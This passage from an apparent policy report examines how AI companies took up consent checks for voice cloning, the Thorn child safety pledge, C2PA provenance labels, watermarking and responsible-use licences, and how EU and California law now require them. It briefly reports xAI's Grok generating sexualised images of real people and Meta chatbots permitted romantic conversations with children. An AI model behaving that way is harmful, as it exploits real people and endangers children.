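Governments reacted faster than they had to any earlier cloning scandal. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, and Ireland's data protection authority began its own inquiry in February. The British, Irish and European investigations were still open at the end of that month. Ofcom explained that the Online Safety Act did not cover every chatbot, so it could more easily pursue X for what appeared on the network than xAI for what Grok made elsewhere.

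### The parts that became law

Tennessee was the first US state to legislate specifically against AI voice cloning. Its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added the voice to the personal attributes that state law protects. People can sue those who use their voices without authorisation, as well as the supplier of a tool whose primary purpose is to make unauthorised copies. A general-purpose model would probably not meet that definition, so the act puts less pressure on a company like Google than on a specialist startup.

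The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, covers a narrower harm nationwide. It criminalized knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the act addresses publication, a company whose model only generates an image has fewer duties under it than a platform that displays one. In January 2026, during the Grok scandal, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue those who create or share such images.

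A general federal rule has taken longer. The NO FAKES bill would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Its sponsors introduced it in 2024 and again in April 2025, but it had not become law by early 2026. OpenAI and YouTube both supported it. Their support may have been sincere, but the bill also posed little risk to them because, like Tennessee's law, it limits toolmakers' liability to products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas.

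None of these laws orders a developer to collect a recorded statement before it clones a voice. The checks at Microsoft, OpenAI and Google therefore go beyond what the statutes demand, although the threat of lawsuits is a reason to have them. On the scale of uptake the dominant developers stand at different levels:

| Developer and product | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, custom voices | Practised | Requires a recorded statement before a customer can train a voice |
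| OpenAI, Voice Engine | Practised, and for a time kept when costly | Withheld a product that smaller rivals were selling |
| OpenAI, Sora 2 | Practised, with failures | Let living users opt in, but exempted the dead and let some actors' likenesses through |
| Google, custom voices | Practised | Rejects any consent wording except its own |
| Meta | Written into policy, practised unevenly | Paid actors for their voices, but hosted celebrity chatbots without permission |
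| xAI, Grok | Written into policy | Had a rule against pornographic likenesses, but its product made sexualised images of real people |

The evidence that Microsoft and Google practise this norm comes mostly from the companies' own documentation. Consumer Reports tried to break the safeguards of six smaller firms, and a similar test of the large developers' voice services would provide stronger evidence than another published policy.

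## Codes of conduct for synthetic media and child safety

A startup can try to persuade large rivals directly, as D-ID did with its pledge on animated faces. It can also help a non-profit write a common code and let the non-profit collect signatures. The Partnership on AI published a code for synthetic media in February 2023, and three startups that already had consent rules helped launch it. In April 2024 two other non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, announced a pledge against child sexual abuse material that most of the leading developers had already signed.

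### Who wrote the synthetic media code

The Partnership on AI brings together companies, universities, news organisations and campaign groups, and is only partly independent of the companies it advises. Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and IBM founded it in 2016, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media*, and technology companies have helped to fund its work. A code from the Partnership is therefore weaker evidence of outsiders changing an industry than a code from a campaign group would be.

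Drafting lasted from January 2022 to January 2023. Partnership on AI's website for the code, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, describes a steering committee and a working group that each met every two weeks, a call for public comments and a meeting with a group of synthetic media startups. More than 50 organisations helped to refine the text. The Partnership acted as "primary arbiter" of the wording and deliberately limited the role of policymakers. Startups therefore had a say, but the Partnership's account of the drafting does not attribute any of the wording to them.

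### Duties for builders, creators and distributors

The Partnership on AI (2023) published the code as twenty numbered practices, divided among those who build the tools, those who make synthetic media with them, and those who distribute the results. Under the code, builders should explain their tools' capabilities and risks, publish an acceptable use policy, seek to enforce it, and make "best efforts" to mark output as synthetic.

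Creators should disclose synthetic elements, especially when not knowing about them would change how an audience understands the work. They should also explain how they obtained informed consent from the people they depict, except in reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive work. Distributors should label synthetic media when they are confident they have detected it. Broadcasters and other distributors that choose what they publish should also make sure the people shown have consented. Social networks, which mostly carry their users' material, should look for harmful synthetic media and label, demote or remove it.

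Disclosure can be direct, such as a caption that viewers see, or indirect, such as a watermark or a provenance record that software reads. The code recommends both, and which to use depends on the circumstances.

The consent duties fall on creators and broadcasters. None of the common code's practices requires a builder to check consent before its tool copies a face or voice, and a builder could arguably comply with a use policy and a box for customers to tick. Synthesia and Descript had been checking consent since before the drafting began, so the code required less of builders on consent than the stricter startups already required of themselves. Hockerts and Wüstenhagen would expect this from a standard that has to suit large companies too.

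### The supporters

Ten organisations backed the code at its launch on 27 February 2023 (Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*). They were Adobe, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating company Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, the human rights group WITNESS, and the startups Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Meta and Microsoft joined on 14 June, with statements published in Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Meta and Microsoft to Join Framework for Collective Action* (2023), and Google followed on 14 July. Partnership on AI's *PAI Welcomes Diverse Cohort of Partners to Synthetic Media Framework* introduced five later supporters, including Thorn and the image-authentication startup Truepic, which brought the total to eighteen. Amazon and IBM, which helped found the Partnership, are not among them.

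Three startups signed the code several months before Meta, Microsoft and Google, but this is weak evidence that the norm spread from small firms to large ones. The three large companies had belonged to the Partnership since 2016, so they did not need to learn about the code from a startup. Microsoft had required recorded consent for custom voices since 2021. When Google joined, its vice president for trust and safety said the company had already announced plans to put watermarks and metadata into its models. The White House was also negotiating with the leading developers that summer. A week after Google signed, the White House announced voluntary commitments that included marking AI-generated audio and images. The code may have helped these companies agree on terms, but there is little sign that they got the idea from it.

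### The case studies

Supporters promised to take part in meetings and contribute an annual case study. The Partnership does not audit or certify anyone, and it compares the code to "a constitution, not a set of laws". Ten supporters delivered case studies in March 2024, and the Partnership added one on elections. The website lists eight more in a second group, although its account of the November 2024 release mentions only five. Every supporter has therefore submitted at least one.

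D-ID's case was a campaign that used its software to animate pictures of women killed in domestic violence. The women could not consent, so the company sought consent from their immediate families, who also helped write the scripts. In Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*, D-ID's Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech said the code had guided the company to involve families, domestic violence experts and a law firm. This is direct testimony that the code affected a decision, though it comes from a startup that had published its own ethical pledge two years earlier.

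OpenAI wrote about building disclosure into images from DALL·E, its image generator. It worried that policymakers and the public might trust such signals too much, and it described how it had changed its approach to detecting AI-written text. OpenAI disclosed some of its reasoning about labels, where it was making progress, but not about consent. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) reviewed all eleven cases for the Partnership in *From Principles to Practices* and drew seven recommendations. One was that builders should screen content themselves instead of leaving the work to social networks. Synthesia already did this and gave examples of borderline videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency. TikTok said its labelling would improve if builders marked their output.

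Two broadcasters applied the code to similar problems and reached opposite decisions. The BBC used AI to replace people's faces in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. CBC News considered using AI to hide a source's identity but decided against it, partly because its audience was not yet familiar with the technology. Both decisions were consistent with the code, so it would be hard to say what either broadcaster could have done to violate it.

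In its own edition of the review, the Partnership on AI (2024) conceded that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to hold off regulation. The Partnership could not compel supporters to follow the practices, so it enforced the duty to report instead. But it let companies choose the scope and detail of their first reports, and its staff had to press them for more. The second round focused on labels and other visible signals, so Google, Meta and Microsoft reported on disclosure and not on consent.

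The code is still online in 2026, but the latest dated activity on its website is the November 2024 release. The Partnership had planned to review the text and collect a case from each supporter every year. The site shows no third round of cases, which suggests reporting has at least slowed, though supporters may still meet in private.

### The pledge against child sexual abuse material

Thorn is an American non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. All Tech Is Human, its partner in the pledge, organises people who work on responsible technology. Their *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, sent to the American standards agency NIST, explains that from July 2023 they convened representatives of leading AI companies to define safeguards together. Some of those companies then helped to write the paper behind the pledge. The large developers were therefore joint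 authors of the rule from an early stage. Thorn also supplies detection software to AI companies, including OpenAI, so it has a commercial interest in the norm as well as a charitable one.

The pledge has nine commitments, which Thorn (2024) groups by stage:

- **Development:** Companies remove abuse material from training data, test whether models can produce it, and develop provenance or detection tools that take deliberate misuse into account.
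- **Deployment:** They block abusive requests and output, assess models before hosting them, and try to include a child safety section in each model's documentation.
- **Maintenance:** They remove abusive models and "nudifying" services from their platforms and search results, pay for research, and keep abuse material off their platforms.

Companies promised to delete illegal pictures from training data and also to address the mixture of adult pornography and innocent pictures of children, because a model trained on both may combine them. This is much more specific than a promise of "best efforts" at disclosure, although the pledge also contains vague phrases, such as "as technically feasible".

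Polgar (2024) announced the first ten signatories on 23 April in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*. The large signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four were Mistral AI and Stability AI, smaller developers with well-known models; Civitai, which hosts image models that its users upload; and Metaphysic, which makes digital effects for films. Invoke, which sells image-generation software, joined in July 2024. Meta (2024) qualified its signature by saying it would apply the principles "as appropriate".

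Apple, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list. xAI's absence matters most in hindsight, given the Grok scandal. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed, and their chatbots refused the requests that Grok accepted. However, those requests concerned adults, and signing may simply identify companies that were already more careful. Runway, a video company, is also not on the list, but McDowell (2026), in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, writes that Runway's approach "closely aligns" with the principles and calls them an industry standard.

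### What the small signatories reported

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that each company report its progress every three months. Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke, the three companies with the fewest staff, agreed. The other eight, including all the large developers, agreed only to report yearly.

The first report, by Portnoff (2024), in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, graded Civitai and Metaphysic on each of the nine commitments:

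| Status in July 2024 | Civitai | Metaphysic |
|---|---|---|
| No current gaps | 1 | 4 |
| Some progress | 4 | 3 |
| Not started | 2 | 1 |
| Not applicable | 2 | 1 |

Civitai screened users' prompts but did not automatically check the generated images, which Portnoff listed as a gap. In October, according to Thorn's running record (2025), Civitai reported no further progress and said it had other priorities. By January 2025, it had added a check on generated images and banned tools for undressing people. Civitai may have had other reasons to act, but few other parts of the record show a gap followed by inaction and then a remedy.

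A more serious problem remained at Civitai, where many models derive from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available image model that was trained on data containing child abuse material and can produce more of it. In November 2024 it was the most popular base model among offenders on dark web child abuse sites, according to the first annual *Safety by Design* report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025). Civitai had protected the models it ran on its own servers, but it still let people download others without the same safeguard. It also did not test new uploads for this danger before hosting them, and said it lacked the hardware to test at full scale. By then it had removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce abuse material, and had restored 15 of them with safeguards.

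Metaphysic had the easiest task because it used film studios' own footage and gave nobody outside the company access to its models. Even so, it had only rehearsed the stress tests it had promised. Invoke was surprised by how often people tried to make abuse material on a commercial service. It reported 3,302 attempts to the authorities and spent $244,000 on protective research and tools, but still had no system for detecting known abuse images that customers uploaded.

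### What the large signatories reported

The annual report covers April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could answer Thorn's survey, send a link to an existing report, or do both. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI only sent links. Thorn also offered to compare what each company had done with what it had promised, but the published comparisons cover only Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral. No large developer has a public list of unmet commitments, but this reflects a choice about scrutiny and doesn't show that they met all their commitments. Thorn did not verify any company's answers.

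Google gave the most detail on testing. It had written more than 19,000 hostile prompts about child safety and used them in exercises that evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024. It also found abuse material in several training datasets before using them, and reported it. OpenAI said it scanned uploads and output and had a person review every flagged image and video. Anthropic, whose models did not make images, had detected and reported 859 uploads of abuse material. A year after promising to keep such material out of its training data, it was still setting up a system to match that data against lists of known abuse images.

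The commitment to include a child safety section in model documentation is easier to check, because no company would add such a section by accident. Anthropic said that during the reporting year it had added one to its model cards, the documents that describe each model. Google described its model cards in general terms, and Meta pointed to a guide for developers. OpenAI said it encouraged responsibility through "close collaboration and communication with its product team". Of the four large developers that answered the survey, only Anthropic reported doing what the commitment specified. Its new section is probably the clearest change at a large developer that can be traced to the wording of the pledge.

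Outside evidence is less favourable to the companies than their own reports. Meta told Thorn about its policies against sexualising children and its filters on chatbot responses. In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that had permitted chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Thorn's survey had not revealed this, which is a reason for caution about the other companies' answers too.

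### Which code changed conduct more

The child safety pledge probably changed more than the synthetic media code did, although the proven changes are modest and the best of them happened at Civitai. The best evidence that the synthetic media code influenced a decision is D-ID's testimony. The nearest equivalent among large developers is Meta's statement to Thorn that its invisible image markers "align with" the Partnership's best practices, but the markers could do so even if Meta changed nothing because of the code.

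Criminal law explains much of the difference in enthusiasm. Possessing and distributing child sexual abuse material was a crime long before generative AI, and American law requires online services to report any they find. Google has offered other companies free tools for detecting it since 2014. Developers that signed the pledge therefore promised, in large part, to avoid a crime that would also have ruined their reputations. The rapid agreement also fits Finnemore and Sikkink's theory, but it cannot be used to test the theory because the law also gave developers a reason to sign.

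The law explains less about details such as the child safety section in a model card or a check on Civitai's output. No American statute required either, and the pledge seems to have had an effect of its own on details like these. Legislation also delayed or limited some work. Mistral said it was waiting for final details of the European Union's AI Act before settling its approach to documentation, testing and provenance. Meta pointed out that US law forbids creating abuse material even as a test, which limits how far a developer can examine its own model.

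Specific duties helped because Thorn could say what a company had not done. The Partnership could ask a supporter to describe a hard decision but could seldom say that the supporter had failed. Public reporting seems to have worked when it was frequent, used the same questions each time and included a list of gaps, as it did for Civitai. It was much weaker when a company could choose its topic or send a link. After the first year, Thorn moved to annual reports for all companies "who choose to participate", so even the small firms now face less regular scrutiny.

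Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) counts hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and hundreds of removed models, and concludes that the approach is effective when companies apply it rigorously. These totals are hard to interpret without figures from before the pledge, because they rise both when detection improves and when more people misuse a service. Thorn's list of failures is more informative. Almost no openly released models carried durable provenance signals, model hosts and search engines did not consistently screen for abusive tools, and Thorn saw no meaningful safeguards against using AI agents to automate sexual extortion.

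The large developers' positions on the two codes, leaving aside consent, were as follows:

| Developer | Disclosure under the synthetic media code | Child safety pledge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Practised for images | Practised, by its own account |
| Google | Practised, by its own account | Practised, by its own account |
| Meta | Practised for images, by its own account | Written into policy, practised unevenly |
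| Microsoft | Practised on LinkedIn, by its own account | At least endorsed; sent its own report |
| Amazon | Not a supporter | At least endorsed; sent its own report |
| Anthropic | Not a supporter | Practised in part |
| xAI | Not a supporter | Not a signatory |

Nobody has shown that any of these companies kept to either code when doing so required a significant sacrifice. The child safety commitments may not stay voluntary for long. Thorn has led work on an international technical standard, which went to a ballot in September 2025, and it contributed to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. In December 2025 Thorn and the UK government's AI Security Institute published a joint safety protocol for developers and model hosts. As governments and standards bodies adopt the pledge's safeguards, it will become harder to tell whether a company follows them because it signed in 2024.

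## Labels that record where an image or video came from

Content provenance is a record of where a piece of media came from and how it was later changed. An editor who receives a photograph of a bombed street can use such a record to learn which camera took it and whether anyone has altered it. The record can also show viewers that a picture came from an AI model. The Partnership on AI asked companies to apply such labels in its synthetic media code, but one company's label is useful only if other companies' software can read it. A coalition had begun to write a common format two years before the code appeared.

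### Mixed origins

Some of the earliest work came from people who document human rights abuses. WITNESS, the human rights group that later supported the synthetic media code, trains people to film such abuses. In the early 2010s it worked with the Guardian Project, which develops privacy software, on InformaCam, a phone app that attached evidence of time and place to a recording so that a court might accept it. Truepic, a San Diego startup that dates its start to 2016 (Truepic, 2023), built a business on a similar idea.

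In November 2019 Adobe, which makes Photoshop, announced the Content Authenticity Initiative with Twitter and the *New York Times*. In February 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, Intel, the chip designer Arm and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The initiative promotes labels that record where an image or video came from, and the coalition writes the technical standard for them. Labels that follow the standard are called Content Credentials.

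Truepic was the only startup among the coalition's six founders. Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC were already large, so provenance labelling is only partly an example of a norm spreading from small organisations to large ones. It is more like environmental reporting, which large companies started. Truepic sold signed photographs before there was a standard for them, then helped write the standard. It stood to gain from wide adoption because it supplies the technology.

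WITNESS was more ambivalent. Its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* warned that a mark of authenticity could harm the people who most need others to believe them. A record of time, place and device can lead the police to someone who filmed officers. Editors or judges might also distrust unmarked footage from people who remove that data for safety or own an old phone. WITNESS still joined the coalition and helped lead its work on possible harms. The standard does not require creators to give their names, which matches WITNESS's advice, although news organisations that protect their sources had reason to want the same thing.

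### How a signed record works

When ChatGPT generates an image, OpenAI's software stores a manifest, a small block of data, in the image file. The manifest contains statements about the image, such as that generative AI created it. It also contains a hash, a short string of characters that the software computes from the file's content. Changing even one pixel would produce a different hash. The software then signs the manifest with a cryptographic key that only OpenAI holds.

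The user now opens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard and darkens the sky. When the user saves the picture, the program adds another manifest, which lists the edit, refers to the original picture and its manifest, and contains a hash of the darker image. The program's maker signs this manifest with its own key. PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026) describes the aim as a verifiable chain of custody, like the paperwork that follows evidence from a crime scene to a court.

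A viewer's software works through the chain in reverse. It checks each signature against the signer's public certificate, checks whether the signer is trusted, and recomputes the picture's hash. If somebody has altered the picture without adding a new signed manifest, the hashes will not match and the software will report a problem.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the signed statements are true. For example, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a screen that displays a fake. The records are also easy to delete, although journalists often call them tamperproof, and the file that remains looks like any ordinary picture without a record. The system therefore helps honest people show where their work came from but does little to catch people determined to deceive.

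### Where the record gets lost

Most AI pictures lose their records through ordinary handling, without anyone trying to deceive. The problem can start with the tool that generates them. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, released in March 2026 by the online investigations publication Indicator, found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai, even though Meta sat on the coalition's steering committee. Meta instead used a simpler tag designed by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* found that Instagram recognised some of the tagged images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

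An image or video can lose its record of origin when someone saves a copy. The download button in OpenAI's Sora kept the credentials in the video file, but The Decoder found that right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. Taking a screenshot also removes the credentials, because the phone creates a new file.

The next risk comes at upload, when social networks compress and resize what their users post. This processing discards the record unless engineers have arranged to keep it. *Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) describes three add-ons for Drupal, a free system for running websites. One reads the credentials of an uploaded image, another stores the editor's decision about how to label it, and the third signs the resized copies that the site publishes. If add-ons for a free system can do this, technical difficulty is a weak excuse for companies the size of Google and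 Meta, though they have to do it for billions of files.

A platform may read the record without showing it to users. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes used it only internally. Platforms that do show it vary in how much they reveal. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* describes LinkedIn's small "CR" badge, which opens to show the software or camera used, the date and the organisation that issued the credentials. Meta's "AI Info" icon opens a panel that explains why the label is there and whether AI created the picture or only modified it. Viewers have to notice and select a small symbol to see the details on either platform.

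### Marks hidden in the pixels

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot or an upload that discards the file's metadata. Google released its watermarking system, SynthID, in August 2023. SynthID marks an image by slightly changing pixels across it, in a way that people can't see but a matching detector can find.

A watermark also carries much less information than a signed manifest, which can list a whole history of edits. It mainly shows that a certain company's model produced the image, and only someone with the right detector can read it. Determined users can also damage it. Jason Soroko of Sectigo told TechNewsWorld that simple edits such as crops and resizes can weaken a mark in the pixels. He preferred signed credentials, though his company sells digital certificates. SynthID did well in a small test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the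 reliability of news sources. NewsGuard removed the visible watermarks from five images made by Google's own generator, and Google's chatbot Gemini still identified all five as AI-made.

Google has persuaded other companies to use the system. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. OpenAI now has a public page that checks uploaded images and audio files for both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. Watermarking has thus spread from one dominant developer to another and to ElevenLabs, a much smaller company. DiMaggio and Powell's theory is more consistent with this pattern than with the hope that startups will lead.

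### The large developers join in 2024

Google joined C2PA's steering committee in February 2024, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September. TikTok was an ordinary member until it joined the committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

The companies gave only general reasons in public. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* gave its purpose as promoting industry standards. A Google vice president spoke that September of helping people understand how content was made and modified. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had said in February that users told the company they appreciated transparency about the new technology. None of the companies credited Truepic, WITNESS or any other small organisation in these statements.

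The dates suggest other motives. The White House commitments of July 2023 already covered marking AI content. European negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act that December, and a California senator introduced a bill on AI labels the following month. Elections were due in 2024 in the United States, India, the European Union and many other places. Twenty technology companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, signed an accord against deceptive election content at a conference in Munich that February. The accord mentioned provenance and watermarks. A company that expected to need a labelling system before long had good reason to help govern the leading one.

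### What testers found on the platforms

In October 2025 the *Washington Post* made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin. Its notice, which viewers had to click to find in the description, called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. All eight platforms removed the credentials or left users no way to see them. One clip is too small a sample for estimating a percentage, but it is better evidence of whether these platforms strip credentials, because a platform usually processes every upload the same way.

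Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta of Indicator ran a larger test the same month. They published AI images and videos on five platforms over three weeks and counted the posts that received a correct label. Mantzarlis repeated the test in March 2026 with files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, instead examined AI images that already appeared in the platforms' search results.

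| Test | Sample | Visibly labelled as AI or synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform, in the description |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 posts, or 33 per cent |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67 per cent each, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |
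| AI Forensics | AI images in search results on TikTok and Instagram | About half on TikTok, 23 per cent of 13 posts on Instagram |

Indicator's testers used well-known generators, did not try to hide the content's origin, and chose platforms that had promised to label AI content. A propagandist would use a generator that adds no marks, or would remove the marks. The results therefore probably overstate how often platforms would label deceptive material.

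The failures had different causes. In the first audit, TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators. By March, Google was adding C2PA metadata more consistently, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models correctly. The results also depended on which device the tester used to upload a file. Every platform except Instagram had improved, though part of the change could be due to a different mix of files.

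Meta's result is an example of decoupling, and is the hardest to reconcile with the company's public position. Meta promised labels in early 2024 and had helped to govern the standard since that September, yet eighteen months later Instagram labelled one synthetic image in seven. Meta did not dispute the first audit's findings. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress, and a Google spokesperson told the *Post* much the same about adoption of the standard.

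### The laws that now require marking

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that supply generative systems, to add machine-readable marks to their output. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply with this requirement (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Deployers, the organisations that use those systems in their work, must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The fine for a violation can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

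In June the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a recognised way to comply. Signatories must mark images, audio and video with both signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). They must also watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They must offer a detector that is free to most users, and make detection work across companies by 2 February 2027.

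The European Commission (2026) lists 266 signatories as of 18 November, 103 of which signed the part for providers. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Synthesia have signed. Amazon, xAI and TikTok are not on the list, and neither is Adobe, which did more than any other company to start the practice. Companies that don't sign can comply by other means, but they have to show national authorities that those means are good enough.

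California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It originally covered generative systems with more than a million monthly users, but legislators amended it within two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains the amendment, SB 1000, which became law on 30 September and took effect immediately. The act now covers any provider whose generative system is publicly accessible in California, however small. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden one, where technically feasible, that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. The hidden label must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and providers must offer a free tool for reading it.

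Under the amended act, that tool generally may not reveal personal information it finds in a file unless the person consents. The rule addresses the danger to people who film abuses, which WITNESS described in 2019. WITNESS may not have prompted the rule, since privacy is a common concern in Californian legislation.

The act also covers the companies that did worst in the audits. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data and show it clearly to users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Requirements for makers of cameras and recorders start a year later. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Article 50, by contrast, mainly binds those who supply AI systems or use them professionally, and does not directly require a social network to preserve the provenance data on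 a picture that a private user uploads. Utah and Washington have passed provenance requirements similar to California's, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*.

Early compliance was poor. On 12 August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS published a census of thirteen companies that exceeded California's original threshold, according to outside estimates of their traffic. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of them had no dedicated public detector, in apparent breach of the law. Of the other six companies' detectors, only one recognised every test image from its own company's generator. WITNESS, which had earlier warned about the technology, was now checking whether large companies made it work.

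### Persuasion or expected law

Expected regulation can't explain why the labeling effort began. Adobe announced its initiative in 2019, and the coalition formed two months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The coalition's founders had commercial reasons to act and shared a worry about manipulated news. The evidence points more strongly to law as a motive for later adopters, especially once members had to start using the labels.

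Platforms that promised labels in 2024 labelled about a third of Indicator's posts in late 2025, which suggests that persuasion was not enough. Much of the visible activity came in the months around August 2026, when the EU rules began. YouTube began to label AI videos automatically, and Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, connects this change with the approaching deadline. TikTok joined C2PA's committee three weeks before the rules began. The European Broadcasting Union, or EBU (2026), reports that Meta and TikTok introduced detectors that summer, and also mentions the American midterm elections as a possible motive. OpenAI, which in October 2025 kept its detector for Sora videos private, now offers a public checker for images and audio. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic explained how it would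 mark Claude's text when the European duty took effect.

Google and Meta both signed the European code in late July, within days of the deadline, and both complained about it. Massin wrote for Google that more regulatory complexity could work against Europe's aims for competitiveness, and that overlapping labels might confuse people. Meta warned of labels "overwhelming people". Signing had a practical benefit, because the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. But Meta had refused a different European code for general-purpose models a year earlier, so its signature this time suggests that it found these duties tolerable, perhaps because it already had some of the tools.

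The improvement between Indicator's two audits is the best evidence that something other than law influenced the companies, because it came months before either statute applied. But the companies were already preparing for the deadlines, and the first audit had embarrassed them publicly. These explanations are difficult to separate because the companies have not said why their systems improved.

The coalition's influence is clearer in the content of the rules than in their timing. SB 1000 defines provenance data by reference to widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, a description that fits C2PA well. The European code requires signed metadata, which Content Credentials rely on. The academics who led the drafting of that part of the code said California's act had played "an instrumental role" in it, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark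 AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), though legislators are likely to choose flattering testimony for their own announcements. The practice therefore reached some large developers indirectly. A coalition with one startup among its founders wrote a standard, legislators wrote laws that fitted it, and the laws gave developers a reason to do what many had already endorsed.

The companies stand at different levels as builders of AI tools and as owners of platforms:

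| Company | Marking its own AI output | Showing labels on its platform |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Co-founded the standard | Practised unevenly on LinkedIn |
| Google | Practised, more consistently by March 2026 | Practised unevenly on YouTube |
| OpenAI | Practised, though in October 2025 the developers' version of Sora added no credentials | No separate test of its Sora app |
| Meta | Practised unevenly, with a tag that several rivals failed to read | Written into policy, seldom practised on Instagram |
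| Amazon | At least endorsed | Not tested |
| TikTok | Practised for its own tool | Practised unevenly |
| X and xAI | Not on the European code's list | Left the coalition; showed no label in the *Post*'s test |

No company has yet had to give up much to follow this norm, so none reaches the highest level. Only X has clearly retreated from it. As Twitter, it helped Adobe launch the Content Authenticity Initiative and belonged to C2PA, but it left C2PA after Elon Musk bought the company. Even so, California's law will require X to detect provenance data and show it to users from January 2027.

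## Licences that forbid harmful uses of open models

Consent checks and watermarks depend on software that the developer controls. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone can then download them, run the model on a private computer and remove its safeguards. The developer can still attach a licence that sets legal terms for using the model. Between 2019 and 2022, volunteers and a startup-led research project used licences to forbid harmful uses. Meta and Google later published similar bans, but Google has since dropped them for its newest open models.

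### From a volunteer initiative to Stable Diffusion

Programmers commonly share code under permissive licences, such as the MIT License and Apache 2.0, which allow any use. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that the initiative began in 2019 to promote Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), which restrict what people do with AI. The initiative describes itself as volunteer-driven.

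Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) made the legal case for such licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. Companies had published many ethical guidelines that nobody could enforce, but the owner of a licensed model can sue users who break the terms. A licence also offered a middle course between releasing a model without conditions and withholding it, as OpenAI had at first done with GPT-2. The paper showed how to turn a model's known weaknesses into contract terms. For example, the data for one weather-forecasting model came only from the northeastern United States, so a sample clause forbade using it anywhere else.

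Contractor and McDuff worked at IBM and Microsoft, so the idea came partly from inside the large companies, but the models that made it popular came from outside them. In May 2022 BigScience (2022), a research collaboration led by the startup Hugging Face, wrote a RAIL for its multilingual language model, BLOOM. The people who wrote it then produced a general version, which, according to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, they adapted to cover models that generate images as well as text. The same year, Stability AI, another startup, released the image generator Stable Diffusion with research partners. Stability AI (2023) told the US Congress that people could use it subject to "our ethical use license".

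### What the BLOOM licence requires

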